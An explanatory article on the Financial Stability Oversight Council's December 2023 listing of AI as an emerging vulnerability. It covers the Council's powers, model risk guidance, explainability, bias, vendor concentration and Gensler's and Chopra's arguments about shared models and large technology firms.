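# The Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2023 annual report and its listing of AI as an emerging vulnerability

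## The Council and its decision to list AI in December 2023

The Financial Stability Oversight Council is a committee of the heads of the main financial regulators in the United States. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, to look for dangers that extend beyond any one agency's jurisdiction. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. On 14 December 2023, under Janet Yellen, the Council approved an annual report that listed the use of artificial intelligence in financial services as an "emerging vulnerability". By then, banks and other financial firms were using AI to detect fraud, serve customers, review documents and decide on loans.

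### What the Council is and what it can do

The Council has ten voting members. Nine head federal bodies: the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (which supervises national banks), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Federal Housing Finance Agency and the National Credit Union Administration. The tenth is an insurance expert whom the President appoints for six years. The five nonvoting members, who serve as advisers, are the directors of the Treasury's offices for financial research and insurance and three state officials who oversee insurance, banking and securities.

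The Council's purposes under the Dodd-Frank Act are to identify risks to the country's financial stability, to end the expectation that the government will rescue large financial companies, and to respond to emerging threats. The risks may come from the distress, failure or ordinary business of large, interconnected financial companies, or from outside the financial marketplace. Including outside risks matters for AI because many of the companies that build it are not financial companies.

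Every year the Council must report to Congress on its activities, market and regulatory developments, and potential emerging threats, and it must make recommendations. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Annual Report 2023* (2023) opens with a statement, over the names of all ten voting members, that the issues and recommendations in it "should be fully addressed". The wording is close to boilerplate, since nearly the same text appears at the front of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), which different officials produced under a different president.

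The Council's powers are modest. It mostly gets agencies to share information and coordinate. If an existing regulator can deal with a problem in time, the Council generally encourages it to do so. The Council can also formally recommend that a regulator impose tougher standards on some activity, after consulting the regulator and inviting public comment, but the regulator may decline. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)*, an overview for members of Congress, likewise lists "nonbinding recommendations" among the Council's responsibilities. If no regulator has authority over the companies concerned, the Council can propose a law to Congress.

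Designation is the Council's tool with legal force. The Council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair's. It can also designate a payment or clearing system or activity as systemically important, which subjects it to federal risk-management standards. The Council released the insurer Prudential from designation in October 2018, and no nonbank financial company was under designation when the Council met in December 2023.

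Listing a vulnerability in the annual report involves none of these procedures. The recommendations that accompany a listing are the lightest kind the Council makes. They create no duties for anyone, so a bank that used AI to screen loan applications had the same legal obligations after the listing as before. A listing can still direct attention to a potential risk. Once the Council has identified one, a committee of the members' deputies will generally ask staff groups to consider how the Council might respond.

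### The Analytic Framework

The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (2023) describes how the Council decides what counts as a risk and contains the definitions on which the AI listing rests. The U.S. Treasury announced on 3 November 2023, six weeks before the Council listed AI, that the members had voted unanimously for the framework. It took effect on 14 November.

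The Council defines financial stability as the financial system's resilience to events or conditions that could impair its ability to support economic activity, which includes moving payments, bringing lenders and borrowers together, allocating resources and managing risks. A threat to financial stability is something that could "substantially impair" that ability. The Council added the word "substantially" after commenters on its draft complained that even a trivial impairment might otherwise qualify. A vulnerability is a weakness that exists before a shock and can make it worse. The Council named eight vulnerabilities that most commonly contribute to risk and suggested metrics for most of them.

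| Vulnerability | What the Council means by it | Examples of what to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Debt, derivatives and similar arrangements leave firms less able to meet their obligations | Ratios of assets or debt to equity |
| Liquidity risk and maturity mismatch | Firms lack cash for near-term needs, or pay for long-term assets with short-term borrowing | Short-term debt against high-quality liquid assets |
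| Interconnections | Creditors, borrowers, investors and trading partners have exposures to one another | Total debt, derivatives exposures |
| Operational risks | Systems, processes or market infrastructure fail, for instance after a cyberattack | Cyber incident statistics |
| Complexity or opacity | Outsiders cannot readily tell how a market, activity or firm works | Numbers of affiliates and jurisdictions |
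| Inadequate risk management | Effective controls are missing, or no regulator has the authority to require them | Exposures to particular assets, capital and liquidity |
| Concentration | A few entities hold the exposures or provide an important service | Market shares |
| Destabilizing activities | Practices, even legal and deliberate ones, that disrupt markets or damage institutions | None suggested |

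The framework then sets out four channels through which trouble is most likely to spread. The first is exposures. If a firm defaults or an asset loses value, the firm's lenders or the asset's holders take the loss. The second is asset liquidation, in which firms under pressure sell quickly and the fall in prices forces other holders to sell as well. The third is the loss of a critical function or service. If a provider the market relies on stops working and nobody can supply the same thing at a similar price and quantity, all its customers suffer together. The fourth is contagion, which can occur without any financial link. When people see one firm in difficulty, they lose confidence in others with similar business models or holdings.

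Regulators distinguish between two levels of risk. Firm-level, or microprudential, risk threatens the soundness of a single institution, as when a bank buys a faulty credit model, makes bad loans and loses money. The bank's supervisor can examine the model and order changes. System-wide, or macroprudential, risk comes from the way institutions are connected or behave alike. If several hundred banks relied on the same credit model, each might pass its own examination, and all of them might still cut lending in the same week. The Council exists mainly to address system-wide risk, so the natural question about any item on its list is whether the danger goes beyond individual firms.

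The framework has no numerical test. The Council received 37 comments on its draft, about half of them broadly favorable. Critics found the categories too wide or too vague, and several asked for thresholds at which a vulnerability would become a threat. The Council refused, arguing that a threshold that makes sense in one sector may mean nothing in another. This is a fair point, but it leaves listing as a matter of judgment, and the Council did not have to show that AI had crossed any particular threshold.

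The Council uses "vulnerability" in two senses. The eight vulnerabilities in the framework are general features, such as leverage, that can turn up anywhere. In its annual reports, the Council applies the word to subjects, such as commercial real estate or AI. AI could plausibly involve several of the eight, most obviously opacity and operational risk, but the three pages on AI in the 2023 report do not trace its effects through any of the four channels.

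### The year before the listing

Bank failures dominated 2023 for the Council. In March, depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank withdrew more than 20 percent of their deposits in a single day, and both banks had to close. First Republic Bank lost nearly 60 percent of its deposits in five to seven business days. By comparison, the runs on Continental Illinois in 1984 and on Washington Mutual and Wachovia in 2008 took 7 to 15 business days. The Council blamed the 2023 failures on poor risk management and heavy reliance on uninsured deposits. It said digital banking and social media had helped speed up the runs, and concluded that regulators need to understand how new technology can affect existing risks. The report's pages on AI come directly after this passage but don't refer back to it, even though the March runs were the best recent evidence that technology can change how a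 financial panic unfolds.

Generative AI reached a wide public in the same months. Generative AI systems learn patterns from large datasets and use them to produce new text, software code, images and other material. Financial firms had used older forms of AI for years, and the Council thought the new tools might speed up adoption. On 30 October, President Biden issued an executive order that set new standards for the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. Yellen and the annual report both cited it. The order had made AI a priority across the administration, so it is not surprising that the Council addressed the subject in December.

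None of this amounted to an alarm. In the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Releases 2023 Annual Report* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the report, the overall finding was that the financial system remained resilient and the banking system sound. AI was one of 14 vulnerabilities, which the Council sorted by kind and not by severity:

- Financial risks: commercial real estate, residential real estate, corporate credit, short-term funding markets, digital assets and climate-related risk.
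- Financial institutions: the banking system, investment funds, central counterparties (the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers) and insurance.
- Market structure, operations and technology: the Treasury market, cybersecurity, AI and third-party service providers.

The 2022 list also had 14 entries. The law firm Davis Polk (2024) compared the two lists and identified AI and insurance as the new entries. The Council dropped one heading on the replacement of LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark whose phase-out had finished in June 2023, and another on nonbank companies' provision of financial services in general.

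The Council also chose a restrained term in calling AI a *vulnerability*. In October 2021 it had called climate change an emerging and increasing *threat* to financial stability. The word "threat" appears in the Council's founding statute and has a defined meaning in the new framework.

### The meeting of 14 December 2023

The Council met in two sessions that afternoon. According to the minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (2023), the closed session began at about 2:59 p.m. and lasted almost an hour and a half. Its four items were nonbank mortgage servicers, hedge funds, climate-related risk and cybersecurity. None was about AI, and the closest topic was a Treasury official's update, under cybersecurity, on banks' use of cloud computing.

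Three of the four agenda items were progress reports from groups the Council had already set up on those subjects, so the agenda partly reflected older decisions. It still gives some idea of what the staff was working on. In the hedge fund briefing, members heard about borrowing, margin practices and a specific trade in Treasury securities that could unravel in a crisis. The minutes show no comparable briefing on AI before the vote.

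The open session ran from about 4:28 p.m. to 5:06 p.m. Yellen named four matters on which the Council would keep working, in this order: the new framework, climate risk, AI and cybersecurity. *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen* (Yellen, 2023) devotes five sentences to AI. Yellen said that the Council had identified the use of AI in financial services as a vulnerability and that adoption could accelerate. She added that the President's order had called on agencies to promote safe development, and that the Council would monitor the technology to respond to emerging risks. She ended by saying that responsible innovation could bring benefits such as greater efficiency, but that there were "existing principles and rules for risk management that should be applied."

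In her closing remark, Yellen took the position that supervisors already had rules for managing risk and should apply them to AI as they would to anything else. She did not ask for new rules or announce an inquiry.

Paula Tkac, research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, then summarized the report for the members, skipping AI and climate because Yellen had already covered them. When the members commented, Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell mentioned technology but not AI. Michael Hsu, the Acting Comptroller of the Currency, named AI as an example of an emerging risk, and Rostin Behnam of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission noted that it was being listed for the first time. Only Gary Gensler of the Securities and Exchange Commission and Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau discussed AI at any length, and both worried about dominant models and large technology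 firms. Including Yellen, half of the ten voting members brought up AI.

The members unanimously approved the entire report in a single resolution. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how strongly any of them felt about AI, one of the report's 14 items, or of whether they agreed on what the danger was.

### Was it really the first time?

The Treasury's announcement used the words "for the first time", and the press repeated them. CBS News put them in its headline, *Government report for the first time identifies AI as potential risk*, which also changed "vulnerability" to "potential risk". The listing was new, but the Council had already been paying attention to AI.

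The Council's annual reports covered a related subject as early as 2016. American Banker's *FSOC finds fintech may pose risks to financial stability* reported that the Council had singled out financial innovation, including online marketplace lenders that used algorithms to assess borrowers, as a new source of risk. The 2018 report had a heading for financial innovation but none for AI, and its summary discussed new products and practices in general terms.

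In March 2021, five agencies with seats on the Council asked the public how financial institutions were using AI in areas such as fraud prevention and credit underwriting. The OCC announced the request in *Agencies Seek Wide Range of Views* (2021). In the cybersecurity section of its *2021 Annual Report* (2021), the Council observed that financial institutions were rapidly adopting cloud computing and AI. It recommended that agencies consider how such technologies change the sector's risks, and whether supervision and regulation should change in response. This recommendation came two years before the Council listed AI as a vulnerability, and it raised the possibility of changing the rules more directly than Yellen's later remarks did.

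The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Annual Report 2022* (2022) is the closest precedent. It discussed AI in a box roughly a page long, at the end of the section on third-party service providers, but did not list it as a vulnerability. Much of the 2023 text comes from that box, some of it almost word for word. The box already covered the "black box" problem of models whose output people cannot explain, the worry that such models might hide biased or inaccurate results, the need for controls on data, and the tendency of some models to fit their training data too closely and then fail in new conditions. It also reported that the agencies' 2021 request had drawn over 100 comment letters.

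The box had no recommendation of its own and did not discuss generative AI. The Council added both in 2023, along with references to the executive order and to a voluntary AI risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. Its assessment of the risks from older kinds of AI had hardly changed from the year before.

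## What the report says about AI and what it recommends

The Council's three-page case for listing AI mostly concerns what can go wrong inside a single institution. Suppose, for example, that a bank replaces its credit-scoring formula for consumer loans with a machine-learning model, a program that works out its own rules from past data. The model uses several hundred facts about each applicant to estimate the chance of default, and the bank turns down anyone whose estimate is above 8 percent. Nobody at the bank can explain exactly how the model arrives at its estimates.

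### What counts as AI

The Financial Stability Oversight Council did not settle on one definition of AI, but it noted that most definitions involve machines doing things that people once thought required human intelligence. It also acknowledged that the line between AI and ordinary statistics is blurred. It said that some forms of regression have been in use for decades and "could arguably be considered a form of AI". Regression fits an equation relating an outcome, such as default, to known factors.

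This broad definition makes AI use hard to measure, and the Council gave no figures on adoption. It wrote that some institutions use AI extensively and others sparingly, and that use can vary between departments of the same firm. It attributed the recent growth to better algorithms, more data, and cheaper storage and processing. It listed the benefits as lower costs, greater efficiency, better accuracy and the ability to find more complex relationships in data. The bank, for example, could find reliable borrowers whom the old formula turned away.

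### Explainability and the 2011 guidance on models

Explainability is how far people can understand why a model produced a given output. Mondaq's *Supervisory Expectations for Artificial Intelligence Outlined by US OCC*, a summary by lawyers of an official's testimony to Congress, applies the term to a bank's own staff, who should understand the model's results and be able to explain them. The Council worried that a "black box" model makes it difficult to assess "conceptual soundness", and so to know whether the model is suitable and reliable.

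That phrase comes from guidance that two banking regulators issued in April 2011, usually known by the number of its covering letter, SR 11-7. The letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions that rest on incorrect or misused model outputs. The attachment, the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), explains how a bank should manage it. People who did not build the model, and who have no stake in whether it passes, should test it. They need the skill to find its faults and enough standing in the bank to get them fixed. Their work has three parts:

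- **Conceptual soundness.** Reviewers examine the design, including the choice of method and variables, and check that the data resemble the bank's own customers or market.
- **Ongoing monitoring.** They check that the model still works as products, customers and markets change, and look into cases where staff overrode it.
- **Outcomes analysis.** They compare the model's predictions with what actually happened, including in periods that the developers did not use to build it.

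The bank should review every model at least once a year and reject one whose faults are too severe to fix. The same standards apply to models it buys from a vendor.

A reviewer could judge the old formula's conceptual soundness largely by reading it. The formula might subtract points for each missed payment and add some for years in the same job, and the reviewer could ask whether each weight made sense. In the new model, the effect of a missed payment may depend on dozens of other facts, so there is no single weight to check. The reviewer can still change the inputs slightly and see whether the estimates jump, a test the regulators recommended for spotting unstable models. This shows how the model behaves in the cases the reviewer tried, but it doesn't explain why the model behaves that way.

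Checking outcomes has limited value because a loan can take years to go bad, and the bank sees results only for the applicants it accepted. If the model wrongly rejects good borrowers, those mistakes never show up in the results, so the bank could see low losses and conclude that the model works well. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned in 2011 that users may think model risk is low simply because the results have been good for the institution.

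The Council put the responsibility for explainability on the institutions that use AI, and said regulators could help ensure that they meet it. It mentioned that techniques for explaining opaque models exist and have strengths and weaknesses, but it did not name any.

### Bias and fair lending

Rejected applicants have the most to lose if the model is also biased, and the Council says a model can "possibly mask" biased results. Even if the bank leaves out race, a combination of address, work history and spending habits can stand in for it, and the model may then overstate the risk of lending to a minority group. A suspicious variable would be fairly easy to find in the old formula, but in the new model the effect could come from many harmless-looking variables at once. Overall accuracy could also stay high because the group is small.

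The Council was firm that rules against discrimination apply to AI. The main federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics, and entitles rejected applicants to the reasons. Both duties apply whatever tool the lender uses, though a bank that cannot explain its model will struggle to give a rejected applicant an accurate reason. Greenfield (2022), the OCC official whose testimony the lawyers summarized, told Congress that the agency supervised banks to ensure that their use of AI did not lead to unfair treatment of consumers.

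The Council called on developers, as well as financial firms and regulators, to be vigilant about errors and bias. It asked nothing else of developers in the pages on AI, and addressed none of the recommendations to them.

Biased lending harms the people it affects, but it is weak grounds for concern about financial stability, since a bank could discriminate for years without endangering itself or any other bank. When the Financial Stability Oversight Council adopted its Analytic Framework, it said that a risk to the availability of financial services for underserved groups might count as the loss of a critical function or service. That could have supported a stronger argument, but the Council did not use it in its discussion of AI.

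### Data

In traditional modeling, a person normally decides which variables to include before analyzing the data. With AI, the data do more to shape the model, so bad data can do more damage. The data may also come from a wider range of sources, including loose collections of documents, and need processing more often. The Council listed data quality, suitability, security, privacy and timeliness as matters for firms to control.

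One danger is overfitting, or following the training data too closely. Suppose the bank trained its model on loans from years of low unemployment. The estimates might be excellent until a recession, then fail when accuracy mattered most. The 2011 guidance contains a similar warning that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times. A recession hits every lender at once, so overfitting is perhaps the closest the Council's AI discussion comes to a system-wide danger, but the Council presented it only as a flaw in individual models.

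Customers also face the risk that their information will be misused or stolen. The Council said a firm that builds its own model should know where the training data came from and whether it has legal permission to use them. If an outside company runs the model, the bank also has to protect the customer records it sends there. The section, which also urges regulators to build expertise, makes a small error in discussing this data. It refers to the data being used to "seed" outside models, but an endnote defines a seed as a series of numbers that tells an AI how to generate an output, which is a different meaning of the word.

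### Generative AI

The Council treated generative AI as a type of machine learning with some extra problems. It can produce false statements in convincing prose, and users may need expertise to notice them. It can give different answers to the same question. Users may not know which sources an answer is based on or how much weight each one had.

The bank in the example might also use a language model to summarize applicants' pay records and tax returns. If the summary gave the wrong income for one applicant, a loan officer with forty files to review could accept it. Running the model again might produce the right figure, which would make the fault harder to find. Depending on the error, the bank would reject a qualified applicant or make a bad loan.

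The Council's strongest warning in the section is that a firm may not fully understand or control the data behind a generative model, which may make proper data governance impossible. A few lines earlier, the Council had called data controls vital to the sound use of AI, yet it did not say whether a bank that cannot properly govern a model's data should stop using the model.

The 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) is also a poor fit for these systems. It defines a model as something that turns data into *quantitative* estimates, so a system that estimates the probability of default qualifies, but one that writes a summary of a tax return probably does not. The regulators left more qualitative methods outside the guidance but said that banks should still control them rigorously. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026, explicitly excludes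 generative AI.

### Vendors, the cloud and the ION attack

The AI section doesn't mention concentration among providers or herding, in which many firms make the same decision because they follow the same signal. It mentions outside companies mainly as recipients of a bank's data. The executive summary, however, lists reliance on third-party vendors as a source of operational risk from AI. The ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators add AI to list of financial stability risks* (2023) quoted that passage the next day.

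The report discusses concentration in its section on third-party service providers, mainly in relation to cloud computing. Unlike the AI pages, this section includes adoption figures. The Council cited a 2023 industry survey in which 98 percent of financial organizations used some form of cloud computing, up 7 percentage points from 2020, and 59 percent stored or processed regulated banking information in the cloud.

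A Treasury paper of February 2023 listed six challenges with cloud services, two of which were market concentration's possible effect on the financial sector's resilience and its influence on contract negotiations. The Treasury then set up a steering group of officials, financial firms and cloud companies with eight lines of work, one of which was to define what the sector regards as cloud concentration risk. Since that definition was still unsettled even though nearly every firm was using cloud services, it is less surprising that the Council did not discuss concentration in AI.

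The Council's best evidence on dependence came from an attack that did not involve AI. Many futures brokers, which handle customers' trades in futures and other cleared derivatives, processed those trades with software from ION, a privately held company based in Ireland. Criminals hit ION with LockBit ransomware on the evening of 30 January 2023, and by the next morning its customers could not use the service. ION did not restore most of its services until 19 February.

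Sixteen of the roughly 60 futures brokers registered with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission at the time used the software. They stopped receiving automatic trade feeds from the exchanges, and their staff had to match and settle trades, work out margin (the collateral that traders post against losses) and prepare reports by hand. Some could not send the commission accurate data on time, which delayed a weekly report on traders' positions that the market follows closely. Commission staff held daily calls with ION, the brokers, exchanges and clearing houses.

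No broker defaulted, and market participants met their margin obligations on time. The Council credited recovery plans, manual workarounds and help from the clearing houses. The case therefore supports both sides of the argument about vendors. One supplier's failure disrupted more than a quarter of the brokers in a market, but they coped because they had another way to do the work and because the clearing houses did not use the ION software.

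The ION outage is only a partial guide to AI failures, because ION's customers knew within hours that something was wrong. If a vendor's loan model started giving bad estimates, it would keep running as usual, and the vendor's customers might not think to switch to a manual process.

### The recommendations

The Council recommended monitoring rapid developments in AI, including generative AI, so that oversight keeps up with or stays ahead of new risks without obstructing efficiency and innovation. To support this, it recommended that financial institutions, market participants and regulators build the expertise and capacity to follow how firms use AI and to identify emerging risks.

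The report did not assign the task of monitoring AI to any agency, set a deadline or call for new data. It went further on short-term funding markets, recommending that Council members develop proposals to collect data wherever a lack of data prevented close monitoring.

The Council also pointed to existing requirements and guidance. In the body of the AI section it wrote that these "also apply to AI", but in the recommendations a few lines later it wrote that they "may apply", and the U.S. Treasury used the weaker version in its announcement. The Council did not explain the difference. It could just be cautious drafting, since a rule may cover one use of AI and not another. "Also apply" is right for the loan model, which lending law and the 2011 guidance plainly covered, while "may apply" is probably more accurate for a chatbot or a document summarizer. A bank's compliance officer could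 not have learned from either sentence which rules governed a generative tool.

The Council also supported two groups whose work was already under way. The G7 Cyber Expert Group coordinates cybersecurity policy for finance among the seven member countries and the European Union, and considers how AI and quantum computing affect the financial system. The other group, which the report supports in its cybersecurity section, is a technology working group of US financial regulators that was studying whether AI and similar tools create new vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit.

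The report's most concrete proposal relevant to AI is in its section on third-party service providers. The Council asked Congress to ensure that the Federal Housing Finance Agency, the National Credit Union Administration and other relevant agencies have adequate power to examine outside providers and enforce rules against them. If the lender in the example were a credit union that bought its model from a vendor, its regulator could examine the credit union but might lack the authority to examine the vendor properly. A new law could close that gap. The Council justified the request mainly on information security grounds and did not mention AI in it.

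### How well the argument holds up

There is a good case for what the Council did. Rules on lending and risk management apply to a bank's decisions whatever tool it uses to make them, so a discriminatory refusal by a neural network is as unlawful as one by a loan officer. Special rules for AI would need a clear boundary between AI and statistics, and the Council had good reason to think none existed. Generative AI had been in wide use for about a year, so rules written in late 2023 might have become outdated. Building expertise costs little and doesn't rule out any other measure later.

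The Analytic Framework partly supports this approach. Under it, the Council prefers to leave problems to existing regulators and considers laws that already reduce a risk. The Council also accepts that data may not exist for every potential risk, so the lack of adoption figures does not rule out listing AI. Weaknesses at individual firms can also affect the whole system, as when the bank failures of March 2023 raised fears of contagion.

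Existing rules deal mostly with the firm-level part of the problem. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should consider its model risk "in the aggregate", including the danger that several models share the same data or methods, but this covers only the models within that bank. A reviewer who follows the guidance perfectly still has no way of knowing whether many other lenders bought the same product.

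In the loan example, the problem also stays within one bank, which makes bad decisions and may lose money before its supervisor steps in. The phrase "financial stability" does not appear in the text of the AI section. In the executive summary, the Council wrote that AI "may also pose risks to financial stability", but it did not explain how.

The report's cybersecurity section describes an attack that destroys customers' confidence in a bank, leads them to withdraw their assets and causes losses in the market. It also describes how corrupted records at a clearing house could create disputes over who owns what, until traders stop trading. The report describes no comparable sequence of events for AI, although the Financial Stability Oversight Council's own framework contained most of what was needed for one, linking opacity to contagion and concentration to the loss of a critical service.

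## The view that the danger lies in shared models and large technology firms

At the Council's meeting on 14 December 2023, Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, described how AI could spread one firm's problem across the financial system, which the report had not explained. He supported the report and accepted its points about explainability, bias and accuracy, but he placed them at the "micro level". He worried more that many firms would come to depend on the same few models. Rohit Chopra, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, worried about the technology companies behind those models and wanted the Council to use its legal powers.

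### Gensler's argument

Building a leading AI model takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, and the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. More users can also bring in more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Gensler therefore thought that a few AI platforms or data aggregators (companies that gather data from many sources and supply it to others) might come to dominate. According to the council's minutes, he pointed to internet search and cloud computing as markets that had already consolidated.

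Other companies then build on the dominant firms' base models, also called foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs. In *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, published by the SEC, Gensler observed that both established companies and startups were already building applications this way. If many lenders or traders receive the same signal from one base model, they may make similar decisions, and he thought this herding could make the financial system more fragile. He thought AI might "play a central role in the after-action reports of a future financial crisis."

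Firms may not know that they rely on the same model. Suppose a regional bank buys loan-screening software from one vendor and a mortgage company buys a different product from another, and both products run on the same base model. Each firm sees only its own vendor, and an examiner who visits one firm sees only that firm's vendor. Gensler named regional banks, mortgage servicers and financial technology startups as firms that might be unaware of such a dependence.

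Gensler thought the existing guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, needed updating for new kinds of AI, but he said even an updated version "will not be sufficient", because it mainly reduces risk at individual firms. The agencies on the Council also regulate particular firms or activities, and a company that supplies a base model may fall outside the authority of all of them. Gensler asked for "new thinking" on system-wide policy and for a review across agencies of how far the financial system depends on particular models and data aggregators, but he did not propose a specific rule.

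Gensler had held this view for at least three years. His speech cites *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, a paper he wrote with Lily Bailey in November 2020, before he joined the commission. They argued that broad adoption of deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, could make financial firms more uniform and more interconnected, and that regulations from an earlier era would probably fall short. Even a fully explainable model could cause these problems if every firm used it. The paper came out two years before ChatGPT, so its argument did not depend on the false statements and changeable answers that worried the Council about generative AI.

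### Ten lenders and one model

Suppose ten lenders each use a credit model that has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the models are independent, a failure at one lender has no bearing on the others, but if all ten lenders use the same model, it either works or fails for all of them.

| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of lenders whose model fails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
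| Chance that at least one lender's model fails | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that three or more fail | 1.2% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten fail | About one in ten trillion | 5% |

The expected number of failures is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 in both cases. The chance of all ten failing together is 0.05^10, or about 1 in 10 trillion, with independent models, and 5 percent with a shared model. Because the chance of at least one failure is much lower with a shared model, people could easily conclude from a run of years without failures that the arrangement was safe.

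An examiner at any one lender would find a 5 percent risk of failure whether lenders shared a model or used separate ones, but the difference matters to borrowers. A borrower wrongly rejected by one lender's faulty model can normally apply to another, but that doesn't help if every lender's model has the same fault.

Even a small shared weakness removes most of the protection that lenders get from using different models, so the result doesn't depend on the extreme assumption of complete sharing. If the lenders' models are mostly different, but one percentage point of the 5 percent chance of failure comes from a flaw they all share, such as an error in the same purchased data, the chance that all ten fail is about 1 percent. That is around a hundred billion times the chance with independent models.

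A shared model might, however, be more reliable, because a large vendor can spend far more on testing than a small lender can. If it failed only 1 percent of the time, the expected number of failures would drop from 0.5 to 0.1. The lenders would then be better off on average unless a joint failure did more than about fifty times the damage of a single one, or five times the damage of ten separate failures. That seems unlikely for a niche loan product but quite plausible for mortgages across a whole country or for trading in Treasury securities. The argument depends mainly on how much worse simultaneous failures are than scattered ones, and Gensler offered no estimate of this.

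The example also supports Gensler's argument more than most real cases would, because it assumes that firms sharing a model also share its failures. Lenders that build on the same base model may add their own customer data and set their own cut-offs, so their products may fail at different times. Concern is better founded where a vendor sells the same finished product to everyone than where firms share only a base model.

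Using separate models would not always prevent funds from selling at the same time. Ten funds might choose investments with ten unrelated models but follow the same rule to sell when prices become too volatile, so they would all sell on the same afternoon. A regulator who wanted to prevent that would have to examine the selling rule, because counting the models' suppliers would not reveal it.

### Chopra and the technology companies

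Chopra's argument was more about corporate power than statistics. In *Prepared Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, he described large technology firms as "creeping into the financial system" by building networks that moved payments and deposit-like balances, running the cloud services that much of the industry depended on, and supplying the foundation models for new uses of AI. Some were larger than the biggest firms on Wall Street. He told the Council it should pay attention to large pools of data as well as large pools of financial assets.

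He cited the bank failures of March 2023 as a lesson. He argued that regulators had "hamstrung themselves" in earlier years by leaving lawful powers unused, and that a handful of large players had then been enough to create chaos. "It is not enough to draft reports, we must also act", he said. He called the annual report a roadmap for using the agencies' powers.

Chopra had in mind the Council's designation powers under Titles I and VIII of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Council had just made it easier to designate nonbank financial companies under Title I, and Chopra wanted it to begin "credibly implementing the authority" in 2024. Title VIII covers payment, clearing and settlement. The Council had never used it to designate an activity, as opposed to an institution such as a clearing house, but Chopra said members were now actively considering doing so.

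These powers are much better suited to payments than to AI. Title I applies only to companies predominantly engaged in financial activities, which the Act defines as having at least 85 percent of revenue or assets tied to those activities. A technology company that earns most of its money from advertising, retail or cloud services would not meet that test, however many banks used its models. Title VIII might cover a technology firm's payment business, but providing a bank with a language model is not a payment activity. Chopra identified real gaps in oversight, but designation would probably have closed only the gap in payments.

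Todd Harper, who chaired the National Credit Union Administration, cited a ransomware attack on a service provider that had affected scores of credit unions at once in the weeks before the meeting. His agency lacked authority over such vendors, and he said the problem was no longer theoretical. Neither this attack nor the one on ION earlier in the year involved AI. Both showed that problems at a single supplier can affect many institutions, which is one part of Gensler's argument, but they had no bearing on the other part, that shared models lead firms to make the same decisions.

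### The muted reaction and the case for existing rules

Early coverage in December 2023 and January 2024, including that of the ABA Banking Journal, CBS News and Davis Polk, mostly described the listing without disputing it. There were few public objections. The Council had imposed no duties, so the industry had little to gain from contesting the listing.

Janet Yellen offered the clearest alternative to Gensler's position, saying in the same meeting that existing principles of risk management should apply to AI. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, made a similar case in a July 2026 letter (GFMA, 2026). It broadly accepted an international regulator's account of AI's risks, but asked for an approach that was "principles-based, proportionate, and technology-neutral" and opposed turning examples of good practice into detailed rules. It also welcomed the point that a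 firm may create risks by *not* adopting AI, for instance if criminals adopt it first.

The case for this position is stronger than its modest tone suggests. Herding is much older than AI. Lenders relied on a few credit-scoring companies, and investors on a few rating agencies, long before foundation models existed. Regulators already have tools for the consequences, including capital and liquidity requirements, and exchanges can halt trading when prices fall too fast. These measures work whether the sellers are people or programs. Rules against concentration could also do harm if they pushed small banks towards weaker models for the sake of variety.

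The weakness of relying on existing tools is that they can't be set at the right level until someone knows where the common dependencies are. A bank holds capital against losses that it and its supervisor can foresee. If neither knows that the bank's competitors use the same model, the buffer may be large enough for a bad year at that bank alone but much too small for a bad year at all of them. This is a reason to collect information on who uses which models, a smaller step than regulating the models themselves.

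### Do AI traders herd?

By late 2026 Gensler's concern had become common among central bankers. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor who had attended the December 2023 meeting by video as a guest, gave a speech in Milan on 16 November titled *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026). He said it was the fourth speech he had devoted exclusively to AI in a year. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reported his warning that traders who used a small group of models with overlapping training data might respond to news in similar ways. A shared flaw or manipulated inputs could then disrupt whole markets.

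Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, had made much the same point in June. Constantin (2026) reports in *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* that she thought autonomous trading agents could amplify price swings if they reacted in unison, and that new regulation might be necessary. An AI agent is a system that takes actions itself, such as placing an order, as well as giving answers.

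These are forecasts. Barr also said that firms did not yet widely use generative AI for autonomous trading. There has been little opportunity for the harm to occur, so the lack of an AI-driven crash so far is weak evidence that the risk is low.

In a 2025 Federal Reserve working paper, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee tested language models in laboratory experiments that economists had designed to study herding in people. Each participant receives private information about an asset's value, sees how others have traded, and decides whether to buy or sell. The models relied mainly on their private information and followed other traders less than people had. The researchers could induce them to herd by telling them to maximize profit when following others was the rational choice.

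This is encouraging, but the tests measured only whether an agent imitates other traders when it has information of its own. Gensler's concern is that traders behave alike because they run on the same model and see the same news, so they could all sell at once even if none of them imitated the others.

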